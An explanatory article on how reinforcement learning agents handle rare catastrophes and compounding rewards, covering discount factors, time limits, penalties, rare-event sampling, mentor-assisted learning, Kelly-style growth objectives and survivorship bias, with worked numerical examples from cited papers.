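The two values are equal at a discount factor of about 0.9992, and below that the robot learns to take the direct route. At 0.99, a standard choice, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value, and an intact robot is worth only 770 points. A 1% chance of losing both the robot and the trip's reward then lowers the expected value by less than 9 points, while the direct route saves ten steps.

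A higher discount factor fixes this, but how high it has to be depends on the hazard. If one direct trip in 1,000 ended in a wreck, the factor would have to exceed 0.99992. Designers who don't know the hazard therefore can't tell whether their factor is high enough. The threshold also depends on the unit of time. If the factor applies per trip instead of per step, any value above about 0.92 leads to the safe route, so 0.99 is high enough.

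A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best at every discount factor close enough to 1. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) notes that such a policy always exists in the standard model. Above a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor, maximizing discounted reward yields a Blackwell optimal policy. For the delivery robot, this threshold is 0.9992. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) uses the threshold to turn the search for such policies into an ordinary discounted problem.

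### Average reward

Designers can also drop the discount factor and maximize the long-run average reward per step. The safe route averages 80/20 = 4 points, while the direct route averages zero because the robot eventually crashes. The safe route scores higher by this measure however small the hazard is, as long as the hazard stays constant.

But the long-run average ignores how soon the loss comes. Suppose the safe route closes, leaving only the direct route and a canal path that also nets 80 points but has a 0.1% chance of a wreck on each trip. Both routes average zero in the long run, although the canal path earns an average of 79,920 points before the wreck, compared with 8,910 for the direct route. A robot that drove straight into the canal would also average zero.

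Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, deal with such ties by maximizing the average reward first and then the bias, which measures how much reward a policy collects along the way compared with its long-run average. When that average is zero, the bias is the expected total reward, so the method prefers the canal path. Ties can remain even then. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a series of increasingly strict criteria that Veinott introduced in 1969, ending in Blackwell optimality.

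The average also makes learning harder. As *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* points out, a small change in a policy can drastically change its average reward, which can make improving the policy in small steps inefficient. A robot that takes the direct route on one trip in 1,000 lasts about 100,000 trips, but its long-run average is zero. If it never takes the direct route, its average is 4. A robot that keeps trying both routes occasionally as it learns therefore always has an average of zero.

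### Runs that ended and runs that someone cut off

Designers usually train an agent in short runs and reset it after each one so that it meets varied situations. A run can end because the agent failed, as when a robot crashes, or because time ran out while it was still working. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) called it a common mistake to treat a timeout as a real ending.

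The mistake matters because many agents learn by bootstrapping. They estimate the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the state after it. The robot earns no rewards after a wreck, so the program should add nothing to the last reward. After a timeout the robot is still intact, so the program should add the discounted estimate of what its future trips are worth.

If the program adds no estimate of future reward when a run ends, whether by a wreck or a timeout, the robot learns as if its working life ended with the run. In 200 steps the direct route earns 1,622 points on average and the safe route 800, so the robot learns to take the direct route even without discounting. The opposite mistake is to treat a wreck as a timeout. The program then counts reward from trips that the wrecked robot will never make, and a wreck loses the robot only the reward of a single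 trip. A program that carries on from the wreck to the start of the next run makes the same error, because it treats the wrecked robot as if it had been replaced.

Pardo and colleagues' remedy is to bootstrap after timeouts but not after real endings. They tested it on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in training runs of a few hundred steps. With it, the Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found that the same change significantly improved results for other simulated walking robots, and noted that researchers often don't document how they handle time limits.

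When a task really does end at the time limit, the agent has to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either stay put for no reward or jump into a trap, which earns one point but loses one point at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. Similarly, a Hopper that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step run, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. The delivery robot's planner also changed its behavior near the end, switching to the direct route for its last 11 trips.

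Another of their examples shows how much risk a time limit can justify. A car is stuck in a queue, nine places from an exit, and earns one point for reaching it. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the run without any penalty. With unlimited time, a car that stays in the queue always reaches the exit, while one that always overtakes reaches it only 35% of the time. With nine steps left, staying has a 0.2% chance of success and overtaking has a 13% chance, so overtaking is the best policy despite a 61% chance of a collision.

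Bootstrapping after a timeout works only if the estimate of the future is reliable. If a wheel bearing tends to fail after 500 steps and every training run stops at 300, the robot's estimate can't include the failure. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states, which would help here only if the designers thought to start some runs with a worn bearing.

### When ending a run costs nothing

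Most programs count all rewards after the end of a run as zero. An agent therefore gains by ending a run if the rewards it would otherwise have collected are negative, and loses if they are positive.

The delivery robot earns 90 points for a direct trip and 80 for a safe one because each delivery brings a fee of 100 points, minus one point per step. If the fee fell to 8 points, each completed direct trip would lose 2 points and each safe trip 12. The direct route would then lose 198 points on average before a wreck ended the losses, while the safe route would lose 1,200 points every 100 trips. A route that wrecked the robot at once would score best because it would end the losses soonest.

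*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example. An agent can reach its goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. If the agent loses one point per step and there is no extra penalty for entering the unsafe state, the best policy is to enter it. The agent heads for the goal only if it would lose more than two points in total by entering the unsafe state.

When a program infers its own rewards, designers may not notice whether those rewards are positive or negative. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied programs that infer rewards from an expert's demonstrations. One common formula produces only positive rewards. In their example, an expert goes straight to the goal in two steps, but an agent that turns back once and then repeats the route collects about 37% more reward. Another formula produces only negative rewards,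 which encourages an agent to end the run early.

One remedy is for the program to also learn a reward for the state after a run ends, by comparing how the expert's runs and the agent's runs finish. That state then no longer has a fixed value of zero, but the method requires demonstrations that show which endings are good.

Positive rewards can also lead an agent to act safely without an explicit penalty for crashing. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained a simulated driving agent with rewards that came partly from vision-language models, which interpret images and text. The agent learned to drive safely even when a collision carried no penalty and only stopped further rewards. The paper attributes this to the ordinary rewards, which signaled danger before a collision. But those rewards lay between 0 and 1, so a collision also deprived the agent of everything it could have earned afterward. The result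 doesn't separate these two explanations. If the rewards had been negative, the second effect could have been reversed, because a collision would have spared the agent further negative rewards.

### Penalties and constraints

The obvious correction is to penalize the agent for a catastrophe. As before, a penalty of more than 910 points rules out the direct route on a single trip. A robot that discounts its rewards at each step needs a larger penalty, because it also values the time the direct route saves. At a discount factor of 0.999, the penalty has to exceed about 970 points, and at 0.99, about 4,750.

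Delay makes matters worse. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider a car that is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The collision is still a few steps away, but the driver can no longer prevent it. If a catastrophe follows such a point of no return within H steps, and the agent pays a penalty C at every step from the catastrophe onward, they prove that the best policy is safe when

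C > (highest reward − lowest reward) / γ^H − highest reward

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the required penalty per step is 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps, and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Thomas and colleagues tested delays of up to 10 steps on four simulated robots, using a learned model to predict the consequences of each action. Their agent earned competitive rewards with fewer safety violations than the methods they compared it with. The proof assumes that actions have no random effects, and the model's predictions become less accurate further into the future.

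Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient penalty for tasks that eventually end, including those with random effects. It is the range of possible rewards multiplied by the longest expected time to the end of a run, divided by a measure of the agent's control over the outcome, so an agent with less control needs a larger penalty. In their experiments, penalties that were too small led to failures, and overly large ones slowed learning.

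Designers rarely know these quantities, so the program estimates the penalty as it learns, from the best and worst values it has seen. But in a random environment it still has to enter unsafe states repeatedly before the penalty is large enough. That may be acceptable in a simulation but not with a single real robot.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that any large enough penalty gives controllers that are safe and perform as well as any safe controller can, provided the agent has some way to avoid failure. If every route has a small hazard, a very large penalty can keep the agent from doing anything useful. Suppose the safe route had a one-in-10,000 chance of a wreck and the owner deducted a million points for each wreck. Each trip would then lose 20 points on average, so the robot would do best to stay in its depot.

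The alternative to a penalty is a constraint, which limits the probability of catastrophe and lets the agent maximize reward within that limit. The owner then doesn't have to decide how many parcels a robot is worth. Many programs enforce the limit with an adjustable penalty, which they raise when the agent exceeds the limit and lower when it doesn't.

A constraint on risk needs a defined period. If the owner accepts a 1% chance of a wreck per trip, the robot can take the direct route every time and is certain to crash eventually. If the owner accepts a 5% chance over the robot's whole life, it can take the direct route five times and must take the safe route from then on.

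Programs trained to stay within a limit can also fail to do so. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had a simulated robot drive to a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the run. They compared their learned penalty with two established constraint methods, both set to allow no collisions. The constraint methods still often broke that limit, while the agent with the learned penalty learned to reach the goal and avoid the hazards.

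### Catastrophes that rarely appear in the data

A penalty has no effect on learning until the agent experiences the penalized event. Programs usually update a policy after a batch of experience, and a batch may contain no catastrophes. The table assumes that the robot takes only direct trips.

| Chance of a wreck per trip | Batches of 1,000 trips without a wreck | Trips needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
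|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

In a batch without a wreck, the direct route looks better in every respect, so the program shifts the policy toward it. Only the occasional batch with a wreck shifts the policy away. If the penalty is large, that shift is large too, and the policy may swing back and forth.

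Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) explain in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* why a larger penalty can't solve this problem. If a car's ordinary reward lies between −1 and 1 and accidents have probability p, the penalty has to be much larger than 1/p to outweigh the ordinary reward on average. The variance of the reward then grows roughly as p times the square of the penalty. For example, if the chance of an accident is one in a billion and the penalty is ten billion points, accidents lower the average reward by 10 points, but the standard deviation is about 316,000. The program would need about 100 billion runs to estimate the average to within a point.

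Liu and Feng (2022) similarly conclude in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that if only one event in a million carries useful information about safety, the other events can make the variance of the learning updates a million times larger. Leaving out those other events would reduce the variance, but the program needs to train on near misses as well as crashes to learn which actions prevented a crash.

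One remedy is importance sampling, in which designers make catastrophes more common in a simulation and then give each one less weight. The weight of an event is its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation. If the robot's true chance of a wreck is one in 10,000 per trip and the simulation raises it to one in two, each wreck gets a weight of 0.0002 and each completed trip a weight of about 2. The averages stay correct, and 1,000 simulated trips contain about 500 wrecks, where before they would probably have contained none. *FIRE* (2022) uses this method for a system that moves computing tasks between servers, which occasionally fail.

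The designers have to know the true hazard to calculate these weights, so the method can only teach the robot to account for hazards they already know. However, designers may know how likely small disturbances such as gusts of wind are without knowing how often they combine to cause a crash. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two methods that learn to sample sequences of disturbances so that failures become common in the samples. These methods estimated the failure probability more accurately than several earlier ones.

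Long runs are difficult because the weights multiply. In the simulation with a hazard of one in two, only about one run in a million completes 20 trips, and it gets a weight of about a million. The estimate for longer runs depends on rare survivors, as the average in the coin game depends on rare winners. Liu and Feng note that this variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests of self-driving cars that use this method cover only short scenes with few other road users.

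Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take safety out of the learning process. The learned part of their program sets goals for the car, such as its speed, its lane and which vehicles to let through. A separate planner, which doesn't learn, then finds a path that stays on the road and keeps clear of other vehicles. The program therefore doesn't need to learn from crashes. But the planner relies on predictions of where other vehicles will go, and it protects only against dangers its designers wrote rules for.

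### Forgetting a catastrophe

An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe can start causing it again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found this in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. These agents train on a store of recent experience. Suppose the store holds the last 100,000 steps and a delivery robot switches to a safe route that takes 20 steps per trip. After 5,000 trips, the store contains no wrecks, so the robot no longer trains on any evidence that the direct route is dangerous. A larger penalty for wrecks makes no difference, because the penalty is recorded only in the experiences that have been replaced.

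Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which a player earns more the higher they stand on a hill but falls off if they go too far. The agent quickly learned to stop in time, but with further training it began to move uphill regardless of its position, and fell. In a standard task where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the network eventually failed at a constant rate. Keeping all past experience doesn't necessarily help, because catastrophes make up a shrinking share of it.

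The proposed remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the chance that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. It trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that came shortly before a catastrophe. The program stores the dangerous states permanently. It multiplies the estimated danger by a constant and subtracts the result from the value of entering a state. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

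The results were less consistent in three Atari games, where Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model scored higher in all three, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as agents without one. Showing the original network its past catastrophes more often did not improve results in the tests where the researchers tried it. The warning also has to come early enough. In the pole task, some agents learned to recognize danger only in the last five steps, when they could no longer save the pole.

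The fear model can reduce the reward an agent earns. If the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, and the fear penalty is scaled by a constant λ, the loss in average reward is at most λ × ε. Lipton and colleagues also prove that a lower discount factor can limit the harm from errors in the fear model. But a lower discount factor also makes the direct route more attractive to the delivery robot.

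### Traps and asking for help

The fear model learns from past catastrophes, which an agent with only one life can't survive to learn from. Any untried action might lead to high reward forever or to a trap, so avoiding it could mean missing the reward and testing it could mean getting trapped. Plaut and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee high reward in such an environment without further assumptions. Researchers have mostly assumed that every error is recoverable, or that the agent knows a safe policy from the start.

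Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The researchers proved in 2024 that this isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides all possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 90% of the sections remain unknown, and in those the agent guesses wrong about half the time. In one version of the construction, a wrong guess has at most a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of surviving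 them all is about one in 77,000.

Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy has to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation has to be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent can then ask the mentor when a situation is too different from earlier ones, and otherwise do what it thinks the mentor would do. It makes few mistakes because it learns the mentor's policy, and each mistake carries little risk because the agent acts alone only in situations similar to earlier ones. As the planned run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

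The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in this way. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the rewards each collects on its own path, so if the agent falls into a trap, the gap in reward grows for the rest of the run. With their method, the average gap per step approaches zero.

The guarantee takes effect very slowly when situations have many features. If n numbers describe a situation, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the length of the run in steps. Leaving out constant factors, an agent whose situation is described by one number asks for help on 1% of steps in a run of 100 million steps. With ten numbers, the run would have to last 10^44 steps to reach the same 1%.

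Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, though reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem. The algorithm is also only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the agent's mentor, so a mentor who always takes the direct route would teach the delivery robot to take it too.

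## Training an agent on the growth of a single run

The delivery robot's rewards add up, so a high enough discount factor or a penalty for wrecks can keep a learning agent off the direct route. Neither helps in the coin game, where the player wins 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% of it on tails. A higher discount factor only strengthens the case for staking everything, and the game has no single catastrophe to penalize.

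### What standard algorithms learn

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) applied proximal policy optimization (PPO) to the coin game. PPO is a popular algorithm that adjusts a neural network in small steps toward actions that did better than expected. The agent started with 100 units and chose what share of its wealth to stake in each round. Its reward was the change in its wealth. The researchers used the default settings, trained the agent for 100,000 episodes (training runs) and then ran the finished policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each.

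The median run ended with 0.00025 units, about the same result as always staking 69%. Staking everything maximizes expected wealth but would have given a far worse median result, so PPO did not learn that policy. It still staked well above 50%, the level at which growth falls to zero.

The mean of the same 100 runs was 115 units, which looks like a 15% profit. When the researchers ran the policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare winners. Even that is a tiny fraction of the true expected value, which would be more than 10^16 for a constant 69% stake. Baumann and colleagues likewise attribute the algorithm's mistake to rare wins. Its 100,000 training episodes include a few enormous wins, and it assigns a high value to the large stakes that produced them.

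Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, found the same failure in two other kinds of agent. One was a deep Q-network that chose between a safe action, which multiplied its wealth by 1.2, and a risky one, which halved its wealth with probability p and otherwise doubled it. The two actions are equally good when

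for expected wealth: 0.5 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 1.2, so p = 53%

for growth: p × ln(0.5) + (1 − p) × ln(2) = ln(1.2), so p = 37%

Between these two values, the risky action has higher expected wealth but lower growth. At p = 50%, for example, it multiplies wealth by 1.25 on average each round, but over a long run the doublings and halvings cancel out. The safe action adds 20% every round. The researchers trained 40 agents at each value of p. Agents that made one choice per episode switched to the safe action at about 53%, as a perfect maximizer of expected wealth would.

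The other agent was an actor-critic, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It decided what share of its wealth to put into an investment that tripled with probability p and otherwise kept only a fifth of its value. To maximize expected wealth, an agent should invest nothing when p is below 29% and everything when it is above. The Kelly share rises from zero at 29% to 100% at 86%. At p = 50%, investing everything loses about 23% a round in the long run, while the Kelly share of 37.5% gains 11%. Agents trained on episodes with one investment again came close to the all-or-nothing policy. Verbruggen and colleagues conclude that a more complex network does not help if it still learns from expected values.

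### Why average reward does not help

Maximizing the long-run average reward per step put the delivery robot on the safe route, so it might seem a natural remedy here too. To calculate it, designers take the expected total over T steps, divide by T and let T grow. In the coin game, a player who starts with 100 units and stakes a share a of their wealth has an expected gain per round of

100 × ((1 + 0.05 × a)^T − 1) / T

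After 100 rounds, this is about 130 units for a player who stakes everything and 2.5 for one who stakes a quarter. After 1,000 rounds, it is about 1.5 × 10^20 for the player who stakes everything. Dividing by T makes little difference to a quantity that grows exponentially, so staking everything still looks best.

In a 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues trace the problem to the order of two operations. Average-reward methods take the expected value before letting T grow, which removes chance before time has any effect. If an evaluator instead follows one run and lets T grow first, the player who stakes everything loses nearly all of the original 100 units and then has almost nothing left to lose, so the average gain per round approaches zero. The average gain of the player who stakes a quarter grows without limit.

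Even in that order, average reward is a crude guide. It is zero for every shrinking policy and infinite for every growing one, so unlike the growth rate, it can't distinguish a 10% stake from a 25% one.

### Learning a transformation of wealth

Baumann and colleagues' remedy changes the reward and keeps the learning algorithm the same. They reward the agent for changes in h, the ergodicity transformation of wealth that Peters and Adamou use in economics. An algorithm that maximizes the expected change in h also maximizes long-run growth.

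For the coin game h is the logarithm, and the agent's reward becomes the change in log wealth. Usually, though, designers don't know the rule by which rewards grow, so the program has to estimate h from data:

1. Play one run and record the agent's wealth at every step.
2. Compare each level of wealth u with the square of the next change, and fit a smooth curve v(u) through the results.
3. Calculate h(x) as the integral of 1/√v(u) from 0 to x.
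4. Train the agent on the changes in h.

The third step scales changes down wherever they are usually large. In the coin game at full stake, wealth u changes by +0.5u or −0.4u, so the average squared change is 0.205 × u² and its square root is 0.45 × u. The scaling is therefore proportional to 1/u, whose integral is the logarithm, so the procedure arrives at Kelly's objective without using the rules of the game as input. In practice the program learns from a finite run, so its curve is only approximate.

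The table shows how PPO did with each reward, again over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds.

| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth | Growth per round in the median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 | −1.3% |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 | 0.40% |
| Change in the learned h | 17,517 | 956,884 | 0.52% |

A player who always staked the Kelly share of 25% would have a median of about 50,000 units and growth of 0.62%. The agent trained on log wealth was too cautious, with a median and mean that both fit a constant stake of about 10%. Some agents trained on transformed rewards got stuck staking nothing, which preserved their wealth. Results varied between training runs, so the table is weak evidence that the learned transformation beats the logarithm.

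For standard tasks, Baumann and colleagues added the procedure to REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that completes a run before it updates the policy. In the cart-pole task, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they trained the modified agent on runs of 100 steps and tested it on runs of 200 steps with a pole twice as long. It did slightly better than ordinary REINFORCE. In the reacher task, where a robot arm moves its tip to a target, they lengthened one part of the arm by half before the test. The ordinary agent ended close to the minimum reward, while the agent with the transformation still performed well. Both results are averages over five runs.

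It is unclear why the transformation would help with the cart-pole. The agent earns one point for every step it keeps the pole up, no matter how many points it already has, so the curve in step 2 is flat, h is a straight line, and the agent should be training on its original reward. The same is true of the delivery robot, whose direct trips each add 90 points until the wreck. The transformation corrects for rewards that compound, but it adds no penalty for a catastrophe that only stops the rewards.

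Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the program needs a complete run before it can estimate h, so it can't be used with algorithms that update after every step. Their h also depends only on the accumulated reward, but in a complex task it may need to vary with the agent's situation and actions.

### The link to risk-sensitive learning

Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning were transforming returns, usually with an exponential, long before ergodicity was discussed in the field. The program maximizes the average of β × e^(β × return), where a negative β makes the agent cautious and a positive one makes it seek risk. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so this turns added rewards into multiplied ones. Baier and colleagues note that their framework for multiplicative rewards also applies to this method.

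Baumann and colleagues worked out that the exponential is an ergodicity transformation only when the return grows roughly like the logarithm of time, quickly at first and then more slowly, as when a robot arm rushes toward a target and then makes fine adjustments. Wealth in the coin game grows in the opposite way. When they tried the exponential there, positive values of β produced numbers too large for the computer, and with negative values the agent always learned to stake nothing.

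This kind of caution doesn't suit compounding, because the best stake under it doesn't depend on the player's wealth. In a single round, the stake that maximizes the exponential objective is ln(1.25) / (0.9 × |β|), or about 0.25/|β| units. With β = −1, a player with 100 units stakes a quarter of a unit. With β = −0.01, the stake is 25 units, which is the Kelly stake for a player with 100 units but a hundredth of the Kelly stake for one with 10,000.

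Exponentials cause numerical problems in other tasks too. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) write that unstable updates had restricted methods that use exponentials to simple tasks. Their algorithm avoids representing the exponential values directly, and it reliably learned cautious policies for simulated robots in risky versions of standard tasks. The theory is also still being developed. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) presents what it describes as the first Q-learning-style algorithms for this objective with discounted rewards.

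Researchers disagree about where the transformation should come from. Baumann and colleagues argue that a machine has no psychology, so its objective should follow from the way its rewards grow. *CurveRL* (2026) takes the more common view that no risk measure is best for everyone and that the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk. The second view seems right to the extent that someone owns the machine. Although the robot has no attitude to risk, its owner may, and two owners can reasonably want different policies from the same robot.

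### Mixing expected reward with growth

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid estimating a transformation at all. They give the agent a weighted mixture of two aims:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted total + λ × long-run growth rate

With λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with λ = 1 only growth counts. For wealth that fluctuates continuously, Sheng and Baumann prove that the growth rate settles at the average of μ − σ²/2 over the states the agent visits, where μ is the average percentage gain in a state and σ² is the variance of that gain. The geometric mean of the changes in wealth estimates this rate, but it requires positive numbers and ordinary rewards can be negative. They therefore use a substitute, which adds up the rewards in a sliding window of N steps, takes the Nth root of the total's absolute value and restores the total's sign.

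Over a window of two rounds in the coin game, an agent that starts with 100 units and stakes everything each round faces four equally likely changes in wealth, +125, −10, −10 and −64. Their signed square roots are 11.2, −3.2, −3.2 and −8, which average −0.8. If the agent stakes a quarter of its wealth each round, the changes are +26.6, +1.25, +1.25 and −19, and the roots average +0.8. The expected change is larger with the full stake, at 10.25 units compared with 2.5. The average root is highest at a stake of about a third, fairly close to the Kelly share.

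The learning rule is a version of multi-step Q-learning, which updates the value of an action from the next N rewards plus the estimated value of the state after them. Sheng and Baumann replace the N rewards with

(1 − λ) × discounted rewards in the window + λ × (1 − γ^N) × signed root

where γ is the discount factor. The 2026 tutorial reports that with λ = 1 the agent learned a winning policy in the coin game. Sheng and Baumann tested several values of λ on two standard tasks. In lunar lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, they used windows of two steps, and every value above zero beat ordinary multi-step Q-learning. In cart-pole, with windows of five steps, most values did. The mean reward rose along with the median.

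The root used as a substitute shrinks large losses as well as large gains, which is a drawback for anyone worried about catastrophes. In a two-step window, a loss of 100 points counts as 10, so it is only ten times as bad as a loss of one point. The logarithm of wealth, by contrast, gives more weight to a loss the closer it brings the agent to ruin. The theory behind the method also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out absorbing states such as a wreck.

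According to the tutorial, the method works only when the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, and designers have to tune both λ and N.

### Repeating the same choice before each update

Verbruggen and colleagues keep the reward and the objective unchanged. In their investment task, the agent picks a share of its wealth to invest, and the simulation applies that share for M rounds so that gains and losses compound. The program then updates the policy using the difference between final and initial wealth. The researchers tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 rounds, with 20 agents per setting and 100,000 episodes each. As M rose, the learned shares moved from all-or-nothing toward the Kelly share, and a fairly small number of rounds was enough for a close match.

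In the task with a safe and a risky action, the agent made a new choice each round, with its current wealth as input. Its switching point moved quickly from 53% toward 37%. The 2026 tutorial reports that training with repeated choices also worked better than single-step training in the coin game.

This result is strange because repetition doesn't change which policy has the highest expected wealth. When p is 50%, investing everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.6 in each round, and investing any smaller share gives lower expected wealth over any number of rounds. An agent that really maximized expected wealth would still invest everything.

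This is probably because the agent hardly ever sees the runs that make the expected value so high. If it invests everything for 20 rounds, 64% of its expected wealth comes from runs with at least 19 wins, and only one run in 50,000 has that many. Even if the agent invested everything throughout training, it would see about two such runs in 100,000 episodes. In most of the other episodes, investing a large share loses money, so the updates push the agent toward smaller shares. Verbruggen and colleagues also write that typical outcomes dominate the agent's experience.

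If so, the remedy depends on limited training data. With enough episodes in each update, the rare winners would reappear and could pull the agent back toward investing everything. A designer who relied on repetition would have to lengthen the episodes as training increased.

Verbruggen and colleagues describe their two problems as simplified and did not test the method on cart-pole or lunar lander. They usually trained separate agents for each value of p. A single agent that had to learn the right share for every p was harder to stabilize and needed more episodes and longer games. The tutorial adds that learning how a state develops over time is difficult in complex environments.

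### Growth rewards in larger systems

All the experiments that compare these three remedies with ordinary training use small tasks, as the 2026 tutorial states. Researchers have also used growth-based rewards in more realistic settings. *When News Gets Old* (2026) trains a program that rebalances a share portfolio every week, with a reward proportional to the change in log wealth after trading costs. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, use the same kind of reward in a betting simulation for language models. They provide three football seasons for training, but their published results are for existing models that they did not train in the simulation.

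The largest example is a language model with 120 billion parameters. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained it in 147 simulated environments and used a growth-based method for the long trading ones. Their algorithm compares 16 runs of the same task and reinforces the better ones. Log wealth causes trouble here, since a single ruined run scores minus infinity. They therefore give each run the score

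(1/β) × (wealth^β / average of wealth^β in the group − 1)

where wealth is measured as a multiple of its starting value. At β = 1 the score favors expected wealth, and as β approaches zero it approaches the Kelly objective. Zarov and colleagues chose β = 0.2582, which gives a ruined run a score of −3.9 before they scale all the scores up. The scores ranked runs much as the Kelly objective would, with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the usual method.

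Zarov and colleagues use the method to make agents more cautious, and it does make them more cautious than maximizing expected wealth would. But for large groups it amounts to maximizing the average of wealth^0.2582, which is bolder than Kelly. The agent's tolerance for risk falls between those of two of Samuelson's investors, Dick, who has logarithmic utility, and Tom, who has square-root utility. In Thorp's continuous model, it would stake about 1.35 times the Kelly amount, which reduces growth by 12% and raises the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth from 50% to 72%. Unlike a Kelly bettor, the agent would also risk ruin for a large enough gain. For example, it would accept a 49% chance of losing everything for a 51% chance of multiplying its wealth by 14.

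It is unclear how much the method helps, because Zarov and colleagues compare only the scores that different objectives assign to runs. They plan to report separately on the wealth of agents trained with those objectives. The change is easy to make. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a risk-sensitive score can replace the usual one with little new code, although that score is meant to make models explore more.

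Another way to stop rare winners from dominating is to ignore the size of a win. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does this in a simulated 90-day business. The program restores the business to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and lets the model continue four times. Each continuation scores one if it is valid and earns more than a reference run did from the same morning, and zero otherwise. But a ruinous loss also scores the same as a narrow miss, so a model that has fallen behind the reference can gamble without risking a lower score.

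## Survivorship and the records of strategies that have not yet failed

Survivorship selection is the distortion that arises when failed cases drop out of the sample someone is judging. Investors who compare funds seldom have complete records, because a fund that goes broke usually disappears from the list. In contrast, when Zarov and colleagues train a language model to trade, the runs that go broke still count.

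### A thousand risky strategies after ten years

Suppose 1,000 risky strategies each gain 20% in a normal year but have a 10% chance of losing everything each year. A further 1,000 strategies are safe and gain 8% every year. Since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, expected wealth grows by 8% a year in both groups. The table shows what happens to each unit of money.

| After | Risky strategies left | Each surviving risky strategy | Average of all 1,000 risky strategies | Each safe strategy |
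|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 900 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 5 years | 590 | 2.49 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 10 years | 349 | 6.19 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 20 years | 122 | 38.3 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| 30 years | 42 | 237 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

After ten years, 349 of the 1,000 risky strategies survive, each worth 6.2 times its original stake. They rank above the 1,000 safe strategies, which are each worth 2.2 times theirs. The ranking omits the 651 risky strategies that failed. Averaging only the survivors therefore overstates the result of the risky strategies by a factor of 2.9 after ten years and 24 after thirty.

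The survivors also look safe. Each has gained exactly 20% every year, so the standard deviation of its returns is zero. But each still has a 10% chance of losing everything in the eleventh year.

Survivorship selection and stopping too early require different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. An evaluator who tests the delivery robots for 20 trips counts every wreck and still finds the direct route ahead, so only a longer test can correct the ranking. For the 1,000 risky strategies, including the 651 failures immediately lowers the average from 6.2 to 2.2. Watching only the survivors for another ten years would widen their lead over the safe strategies from threefold to eightfold.

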